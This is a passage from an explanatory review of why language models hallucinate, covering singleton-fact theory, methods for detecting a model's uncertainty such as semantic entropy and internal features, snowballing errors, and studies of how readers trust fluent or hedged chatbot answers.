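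The paper includes no experiment on references, so poor representation is only a suggested explanation. It fits two findings from the previous section. Smith, Shock and colleagues found that larger models gave more accurate references on equally obscure topics, and Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. On its own, the singleton theorem explains invented birthdays much better than it explains *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

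### Experiments with singletons

No one can count every singleton fact in a commercial chatbot's training text, so researchers have tested the theory on small models and artificial data. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began by training bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and the researchers varied how often the facts were repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. False statements could rise less than singletons because miscalibration also grew, and under the theory a model can make fewer errors when its miscalibration is higher.

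Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. They fine-tuned T5-small, an early Google language model, on invented biographies, about 28% of which were singletons. Near the end of training, they began showing it 5% of the biographies ten times as often. The model's rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, that accuracy would have kept improving slowly.

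The 40% figure does not hold for models built like ChatGPT. In two versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, repetition at the start of training reduced false statements by only 8–10%, and repetition late in training made them more common. The published paper lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers, so it is not an entirely independent check on their theory.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) repeated the bigram test with made-up facts about people, foods and places. They designated 2,000 of 25,000 possible combinations as true and trained each model on a sample of 200. Repeating some of the facts reduced false statements only modestly and unevenly. They also added random noise to the model's counts, a method of protecting private data. Like repetition, the noise damages calibration, but it made false statements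 more common because it gave some probability to combinations that had never occurred. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate. Miscalibration lowers that minimum, but whether the model then makes fewer errors depends on which combinations receive the probability.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, derive a related result mathematically. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement not in its training data. Under the main assumptions of Kalai and Vempala, a model that innovates at all will very probably produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data will not prevent this as long as the model keeps innovating.

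This follows almost directly from the theory's assumption, shared with Kalai and Vempala's, that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. If true statements are also rare, any new statement is almost certainly false. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays. It is less reasonable for the botanist Halina Wierzbnik's nationality, which a model can guess from her surname, and it fails for arithmetic, where a model can correctly answer a sum that nobody has written down. Kalai and Vempala exclude facts that follow from rules, and acknowledge that facts with "a mild systematic component" may not fit their assumptions.

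Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the assumption would rule out nearly all scientific discovery. They replace it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but neither confirms nor rules out. If each statement on the frontier has an even chance of being true, a model that draws on them will produce, on average, one discovery for every falsehood.

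To test this, they trained two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. With more of these singletons, both models more often found the right formula for materials added to a public database after the training data was collected. They also tested one model on unseen materials from the same database release as its training data, and there wrong proposals increased with the share of singletons, as did right ones. This supports the link between singletons and false statements, though a singleton here was a combination of elements, not a single fact. Removing a model's tendency to go beyond its training text would therefore also remove some of its correct guesses.

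### Are hallucinations inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used the theory of computation to argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a function that gives the correct output for every input. No model can learn all the functions that a computer could calculate, so any model used as a general problem solver will get some answers wrong. The standard proof of this kind of result lists all possible models and constructs a function that disagrees with the first model on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that models cannot eliminate hallucination on their own and will always need outside help, such as retrieval or human checks.

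*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint, gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system made of a question-and-answer database connected to a calculator could answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", reply "I don't know" to anything outside its range, and never hallucinate. The preprint concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, since post-training can give up calibration and teach a model to abstain. In a December 2025 talk of the same name, Vempala went further and said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination "all the way down to zero".

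The two sides mostly use different definitions. Xu and his co-authors count "I don't know" as a mismatch whenever a correct answer exists, so by their definition the database with a calculator hallucinates all the time. Kalai and his co-authors always treat abstaining as valid, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, because someone who asks for a birthday and hears "I don't know" has not been misled. The impossibility proof also explains everyday errors poorly, because it shows that there are questions any given model will fail to answer correctly, but not that people will ever ask them. Suzuki, He and colleagues made a similar objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

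Hardly anyone would want to use the counterexample, because it avoids errors by declining almost every question. A useful assistant has to behave like the second model in the table, which answers the 80% it has learned and abstains on the rest. In that idealised example, the two groups are easy to separate because the model gives one date all the probability if it has learned the birthday and no date more than 1/365 if it has not.

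## Can a model tell what it does not know, and why does it answer anyway?

In the birthday example, anyone who could read the ideal model's probabilities could tell its knowledge from its guesses. Real models' probabilities separate the two less clearly, and the user sees only the date the model gives. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of ignorance in a model's probabilities, in how much its answers vary between attempts, and in the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They have found such signs, but some kinds of error occur without them, and models often answer even when the signs are present.

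### Asking a model to grade its own answer

A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer marked as proposed, and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to "(A)" as the next piece of text, and called this P(True).

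Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers, which made it nearly useless. With twenty worked examples, it came much closer to the real success rate. On short-answer questions, it improved again when the prompt also listed five answers the model had produced to the same question. For instance, when the model had to judge "James Monroe" as the third president of the United States, the prompt included its other attempts, two of which were Thomas Jefferson. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and the advantage grew with model size.

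Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones. This makes sense, since a model only writes mistakes that it rates as plausible. The models were well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but their accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

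A model can estimate P(True) only when it has an answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The researchers called this P(IK), for "I know". They had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the training target. They then tested the trained model on tasks other than trivia.

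The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the 52-billion-parameter model could answer from those it could not. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random question the model could answer scores higher than a random question it could not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
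| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model's training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other tasks. Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, was also often poor on new tasks. The model was mostly underconfident on them, and it gave nearly all the story passages a low score.

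P(IK) rose when the model was given relevant evidence. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it was 18% without context and 78% when the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

Kadavath and colleagues recognised that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what a particular model had learned. To check, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining text on questions that only one of them could answer. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's averaged 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model A got right. P(IK) therefore partly reflected what the individual model knew, but gaps of five and seven points suggest that it mostly reflected general difficulty. Nearly all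 these results are for base models, and a version trained with RLHF was much less well calibrated.

### Ten answers to one question

Uncertainty also shows when someone asks a model the same question repeatedly. A model should repeat a fact it has learned but give different details each time when it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. However, a program that simply counted distinct strings would treat "Ulm", "Einstein was born in Ulm" and "the German city of Ulm" as disagreement, even though all three give the same answer.

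Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues at Oxford dealt with this by measuring what they call semantic entropy, the method introduced in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their program first collects ten answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Finally, the program calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

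semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the simpler version, P(c) is the share of the ten answers that fall in group c. The other version weights each answer by the probability the model gave its tokens, and performs about equally well.

Suppose that ten attempts to name the birthplace of the imaginary botanist Halina Wierzbnik come out as follows.

| Meaning | Wording of the answers | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
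|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraków | "Kraków", "In Kraków", "She was born in Kraków", "The city of Kraków" | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Lwów | "Lwów", "In Lwów", "She was born in Lwów" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Warsaw | "Warsaw", "In Warsaw" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Zakopane | "Zakopane" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 1.28. It would have been 0 if all ten answers had meant Ulm, however differently they were worded. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. A chatbot's makers could set a threshold and have the system decline to answer, or search the web, whenever the entropy exceeds it. A user who asks only once doesn't see this variation, and may well get "She was born in Kraków".

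Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open chat models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True). AUROC here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Semantic entropy also did better than P(True) on 150 claims from biographies GPT-4 wrote about 21 people with little online coverage.

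The grouping step can go wrong. Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". Because the year does not imply the day, the program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

A more serious weakness is that the method detects only answers that vary. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement. A model that has learned that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck could repeat this in all ten of ten answers, and the semantic entropy would be 0.

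### Features for known and unknown names

Both methods treat the model as a black box. Other researchers have studied what happens inside it between the question and the answer. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and in each layer every token has a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The numbers mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection. Researchers call these patterns features, and work out what each one represents from the texts in which it becomes active.

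Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this to the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

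They found some features in the middle layers that were active almost only on known names, and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. The same features showed this pattern across all four types of subject. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether the features influence behaviour, the researchers altered them while the smaller chat model responded to 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they boosted the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question. When they removed that feature's pattern from the model's weights, it declined far fewer. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss.

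The sparse autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, so the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names existed before anyone trained the model to decline. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training took over this mechanism and connected it to refusals.

The feature also affects recall. Certain parts of the model, called attention heads, fetch facts from a name's hidden state, and they draw on it more when the name is known. Boosting the unknown-name feature on a famous name made these heads draw less on that name's hidden state.

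The hidden state contained information about what the model knew, but the model's own answers did not reflect it well. When asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", a model of this kind tends to answer "Yes", and Ferrando and colleagues found the same bias for unknown names generally.

The researchers added the feature at about twice the overall size of the hidden state. An intervention this strong shows what the feature can do to an answer, but is weaker evidence of what it normally does. The effects were also smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. A separate feature, active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", distinguished right from wrong answers in an earlier small Gemma model with an AUROC of only 0.73.

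### When a name is only half familiar

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default and leads the model to say that it lacks the information. When a question concerns something familiar, "known answer" features become active and suppress the first group. Claude therefore says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise.

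The default depends on the chat format, in which the model writes as an assistant replying to a user. When the researchers gave the same model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", as a base model would.

The researchers then boosted the "known answer" features in the chat version, which made Claude say, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, Claude sometimes expressed uncertainty instead of answering "basketball". But boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit they had mapped must leave out part of the mechanism.

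Claude can make errors without any intervention when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. Claude then gave a plausible title, that of a famous paper in Karpathy's field. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, Claude eventually declined to answer. It declined without intervention when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher.

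The mistake is possible because the features respond to a person's name, while the answer depends on a particular fact about that person. The document counts of Kandpal, Deng and colleagues also showed that a well-known subject did not guarantee a right answer. A chatbot with a working default refusal should therefore be most likely to invent things about moderately famous people, and least likely to do so about very famous or unknown people. Early chatbots declined too erratically to be reliable about unknown people either.

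Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that its tools may introduce distortions. The Karpathy case is good evidence that a half-familiar name can lead a model to invent an answer in this way, but a single example doesn't show what share of invented answers have this cause.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a wider objection, concluding that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. It separates inventions with no basis in what a model learned from errors that follow a strong but misleading association. In this second kind, the model's internal processing closely resembled the recall of a correct fact. GPT-4's claim that Chuck Palahniuk wrote the 1996 book *Choke* looks like an error of the second kind, since the model had presumably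 learned a strong link between author and title. Both a familiarity feature and a count of varying answers would probably miss it.

### Why the signal to decline arrives too late

If a model has an internal signal that it cannot answer a question but answers anyway, something must keep that signal from determining the reply. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts responsible in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, including questions that have no definite answer and questions about a passage that does not contain the answer.

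Just before a model writes its first token, it has a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write. The researchers collected the tokens that typically begin an admission of ignorance, such as the first token of "Unsure", and treated all others as the beginning of an answer. They then calculated

Δ = z<sub>answer</sub> − z<sub>abstain</sub>

where z<sub>answer</sub> is the highest score among the tokens that begin an answer and z<sub>abstain</sub> the highest among those that begin an abstention. The model leans towards answering if Δ is zero or more. This single number agreed with what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. It was also usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models did register the difference. Often Δ fell but stayed above zero, and the model answered anyway.

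To find which parts produced Δ, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and to the other main processing block in each layer. They then trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. A part counted as promoting answers if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if it stayed closed despite pressure to open. Typically, only about 5% of a model's parts belonged to either group.

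The answer-promoting parts tended to come earlier. Two-thirds of the way through the layers, a model had passed more than twice as many answer-promoting parts as abstention-promoting ones, compared with an even balance near the end. The preference for answering had built up before most of the push towards "I don't know" arrived.

Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold amplification left the share of unanswerable questions they answered well above zero. In the opposite test, amplifying the answer-promoting parts tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, so it was much easier to make these models answer than to make them abstain.

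However, when the researchers removed answer-promoting parts, far more replies changed from abstaining to answering than the reverse. Those parts apparently also help the model distinguish the two kinds of question, so "answer-promoting" is only a rough description.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to decide whether the model should answer, based on the activity of the circuit's parts. This worked better than amplifying the circuit. The network made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than Δ alone, and declined only 12.7% of the answerable questions. The individual parts contained information that was partly lost when the model added their contributions together.

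The study covers answers to unanswerable questions, so it is a poor guide to fabrications about obscure people. Halina Wierzbnik's birthday would have an answer, even if the model had never learned it, and the study did not examine wrong answers to such questions. Semantic entropy, a detection method that had done well on ordinary trivia, averaged an AUROC of about 0.53 on the unanswerable questions, hardly better than guessing. One likely reason is that entropy is low both when a model consistently declines and when it consistently gives the same unsupported answer.

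### How one wrong word leads to more

Once a model has begun its reply with an answer, the text it has already written makes it less likely to change that answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in ChatGPT and GPT-4 with three sets of yes-or-no questions, 1,500 in total. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities.

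ChatGPT's first token was "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4's was 96% of the time. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which is probably too little to test a large number for primality or trace a route through a dozen flights. The first word was often a guess, and the model then wrote an explanation to fit it, because it had learned from human writing that the reasons given after an answer support that answer.

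GPT-4, for example, wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said that it does not. In another case, it named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but separately said that his college was Bowdoin. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false explanations as false when they were presented in isolation, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

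The figures are less informative because the correct answer was "Yes" for every prime question and "No" for every senator and flight question, so a bias towards the wrong word could ruin a model's score. GPT-4 averaged 16.6%, worse than tossing a coin. Similarly, recognising a false explanation always meant rejecting a claim, so a general tendency to say "No" would have inflated the 67% and 87%. The individual contradictions are still hard to explain as gaps in knowledge, since GPT-4 could supply the correct fact when its earlier mistake was not in the context.

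*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to false statements in the conversation, including repeated ones, which strengthen the model's learned association with the invented outcome. This may have affected ChatGPT's answer when the lawyer Steven Schwartz asked it whether *Varghese* was real, because he asked in the same conversation that had produced the case. Zhang and colleagues always started a new conversation.

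Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering. They then made no errors on the senator questions, and error rates fell to 10% or less on the prime-number questions and 30% or less on the flight questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed error, in which a mistake in an early step carried through to later ones. ChatGPT, for instance, counted three flights out of a city that had two, then listed a third flight that did not exist.

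## Why do readers believe fluent errors?

GPT-4 rejected most of its own false explanations when researchers presented them in a new conversation. Few users run such a check. They see one reply, without the model's probabilities or the other answers it might have given, and have to judge it by what they already know and how it reads. The number of errors depends largely on how much training text the model had on the subject, and readers who know little about the subject notice fewer of them.

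### What the model learned and what the reader knows

| | Reader knows the subject | Reader does not know the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Much written about it | Most answers are right. The reader can confirm them and catch the occasional mistake. | Most answers are right. The reader takes them on trust and may pick up a popular misconception. |
| Little written about it | The chatbot invents many details, and the reader recognises them as wrong. | The chatbot invents many details, and the reader cannot tell them from correct ones. |

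Einstein's birthday belongs in the top row and Adam Kalai's in the bottom row. Kalai would know at once that "15-06" was the wrong date, while almost anyone else would have to look it up. The scientists who tried Galactica recognised invented papers because they knew the literature of their fields. Steven Schwartz was an experienced lawyer but did not know aviation law, so he belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. Knowing the particular subject protects a reader from such errors, but working in a related profession may not provide that knowledge.

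Some users of early chatbots reported that the answers were right about things they knew and wrong about everything else. This is partly true, because the subjects many people know about are also the ones many people have written about. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of questions right on well-covered subjects and 40% on thinly covered ones. A general reader asks 50 questions of each kind, and knows enough to judge 40 of the first 50 answers and 10 of the second. Of the answers this reader can judge, 40 out of 50 are right (36 + 4), or 80%. Of the answers the reader can't judge, only 25 out of 50 are right (9 + 16). The reader sees only the 80%, and would have to look up the other answers to discover that half of them are wrong.

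A specialist in a thinly documented field has the opposite experience. If she can judge only 10 of the answers on well-covered subjects but 40 of those on thinly covered subjects, half of the answers she can judge are right, compared with 80% of the answers she can't. The common report therefore describes people who know well-covered subjects, and does not show that a chatbot is reliable on whatever its user knows.

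### Gell-Mann amnesia

In a 2002 talk, the novelist Michael Crichton described how newspaper readers notice that an article on a subject they know is full of errors, then turn the page and trust the paper on foreign affairs. He called this "Gell-Mann amnesia" because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and joked that the famous name made the idea sound more important. This is an anecdote rather than a research finding, and Crichton had opened the talk by promising to offer no facts in support of his views.

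The name also fits someone who catches a chatbot inventing things in their own field and then believes it about another. But Crichton assumed that the rest of the newspaper was no better than the article the reader could check, whereas a chatbot's accuracy varies a great deal between subjects. The specialist in the example would therefore be right to trust it more outside her field, though a general reader would be wrong to do the same.

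Survey evidence fits the anecdote only loosely. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025 for *When Should I Trust This?* In the previous 30 days, 81% had come across at least some false or inaccurate answers, but they still rated chatbots' answers slightly above the middle of a five-point scale for accuracy (3.4) and trustworthiness (3.1). They may have forgotten the errors or reasonably judged that most answers were right. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, people lowered their trust in a chatbot by 1.4 points out of five when they learned that its answer was wrong. These people did not show the amnesia described in the anecdote, but the researchers asked about trust within minutes and did not change the subject.

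### Why good writing is convincing

When a person gives an exact date and the title of a book without hesitating, they have usually learned both somewhere. Most people become vague, hedge or change the subject when they don't know something, because inventing consistent details takes effort and lying is risky. Listeners therefore have good reason to treat detail and ease as signs of knowledge. A language model can produce "7 August 1891" as easily as "in the late nineteenth century", whether or not its training text contained the date, so its wrong answers can be as detailed and fluent as its right ones.

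References have the same effect. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises research showing that users tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, and usually lose that trust if they check the references. The docket number and precedents in the invented *Varghese* opinion probably led Schwartz to trust it.

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this as processing fluency, or how easily a person takes in information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 students judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some statements appeared in colours that were easy to read on a white screen, such as blue and red, and others in fainter colours, such as yellow and light blue. Although colour had nothing to do with whether a statement was true, the students called the fainter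 statements true at about the rate expected by chance and the clearer ones true more often.

The effect was small (d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). Parks and Toth (2006) reported a similar value, 0.12, in a related experiment, and Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) also found that statements in higher contrast seemed truer. Repetition has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 70 studies and found that people judged repeated statements truer than new ones (d = 0.49).

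People can also learn to associate ease of processing with falsehood. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to do this, which reversed the usual judgement, though the reversal was harder to teach when repetition made the statements easy to process than when colour did. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make a claim seem more fake as well as more true. Chatbot users have little chance to learn to link smoothness with falsehood, because a chatbot's false answers read no more smoothly than its true ones.

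Colour contrast is very different from a well-organised paragraph of history or law, so these values don't measure how much a chatbot's prose increases readers' belief. To measure that, researchers have had to show people text that models wrote.

### Readers' confidence and the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how well a model's confidence and its readers' estimates distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an early Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first set of experiments, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They could not see the model's confidence. The researchers calculated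 that confidence from token probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and used the P(True) method for the trivia questions.

The table gives the AUROC for each (guessing would score 0.5).

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

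The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, while readers did only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were also much too confident in the models' answers. The selection of questions probably exaggerated this overconfidence, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50–63% of the selected questions right. In ordinary use, someone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time would be less mistaken.

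In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw answers of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median length of 115 words and short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it. Readers had more confidence in the short explanations than in the bare answers, and more still in the long ones. But they did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference too small to be meaningful.

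Participants given multiple-choice questions also had to choose their own answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were hardly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who rated it lower (0.600 against 0.579), and there was no good evidence that the difference was real. A reader has to know the subject, not just feel knowledgeable about it, to be in the left-hand column of the two-by-two table.

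Help from a model can also leave people confident in their own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who had help checking claims reported an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even in the judgements they got wrong.

### How readers take a plain answer

Most of the false answers in the early records state a date or a case without claiming certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined how people interpret such statements. The researchers first gave exam questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. The models seldom indicated how sure they were when they weren't asked to express confidence or explain their reasoning. When asked to express confidence, they used phrases of certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers they gave with certainty were wrong.

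The researchers then invented an AI agent called Marvin, which answered questions about the capitals of countries such as Palau and Vanuatu. They chose little-known capitals so participants would have to go by the wording. In the first test, 25 people saw a question and only the opening words of Marvin's reply, then chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time and on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly as often, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. Readers took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. A plain sentence stating that Halina Wierzbnik was born on 7 August 1891 would have the same effect.

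Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds each, with feedback after every round. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up.

| How Marvin used certainty and doubt | Good decisions, rounds with misleading wording | Good decisions, other rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always appropriately | – | 97% |
| Certain about five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
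| Doubtful about five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Participants in the second group accepted the confident wrong answers 73% of the time. The misleading answers all came in the first 20 rounds, yet this group was still making worse decisions at the end. It had also begun to accept more of the hedged answers, all of which were wrong. Participants who had seen misplaced doubt instead recovered completely. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who were not trying, which probably raised the scores. But the game shows that people can use a model's expressions of doubt very well when those expressions are accurate and people find out whether the answers were right, though users who ask a chatbot about obscure subjects seldom find out.

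### Does it help when a model expresses doubt?

Steyvers and colleagues found that "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence in an answer. They then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's own confidence. In this subset, readers distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with the ordinary explanations. Readers' own multiple-choice answers did not improve, because they had no better answer to replace the one they now doubted.

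In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, like the one in the title, made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and made their own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges such as "there is uncertainty, but" were less effective.

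Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a fixed answer from a language model. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links before deciding. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

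None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. The shaded words made them agree with the model more often. The other two displays reduced people's confidence in their own answers, and the scores for individual steps also led them to check less outside the chat, as if the scores were a substitute. The researchers used the models' uncertainty estimates without adjusting them, and these are often too confident even when the answer is wrong. The experiment therefore tests displays that developers could easily build, and better estimates might have helped more.

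In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot. The exchange was about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

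Readers who saw a confidence label gave right answers an average accuracy score of 3.77 out of 5 and wrong ones 3.62. The averages for answers labelled high and low confidence were the same two figures, so the labels, which were arbitrary, shifted scores as much as correctness did, by only 0.15 points. Labels may work badly partly because users interpret them differently. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked.

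### When doubt costs the reader a right answer

Hedging a true answer can lead readers to doubt it. Zhou and colleagues' third group made good decisions in only 66% of the rounds with misleading wording, because they looked up answers that Marvin had right. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but reject more of the right ones.

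*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges that a model placed according to its own uncertainty. When the model hedged a correct statement, people rated it as less likely to be correct. They also accepted 18 percentage points fewer of the model's correct statements overall, though this drop was not statistically significant. Hedges placed only on statements known to be wrong did not significantly affect how often people accepted correct ones. A chatbot in ordinary use has no list of its errors, so it will sometimes hedge a correct answer.

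People seem to reject few correct answers when those answers contain no hedges. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right. But broken links and changed answers reduced their confidence. For example, when one participant asked whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. Such a contradiction gives a reader who knows nothing about the subject a reason to doubt the answer, but only if the conversation goes on long enough for the contradiction to appear.

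### Readers who are not fooled

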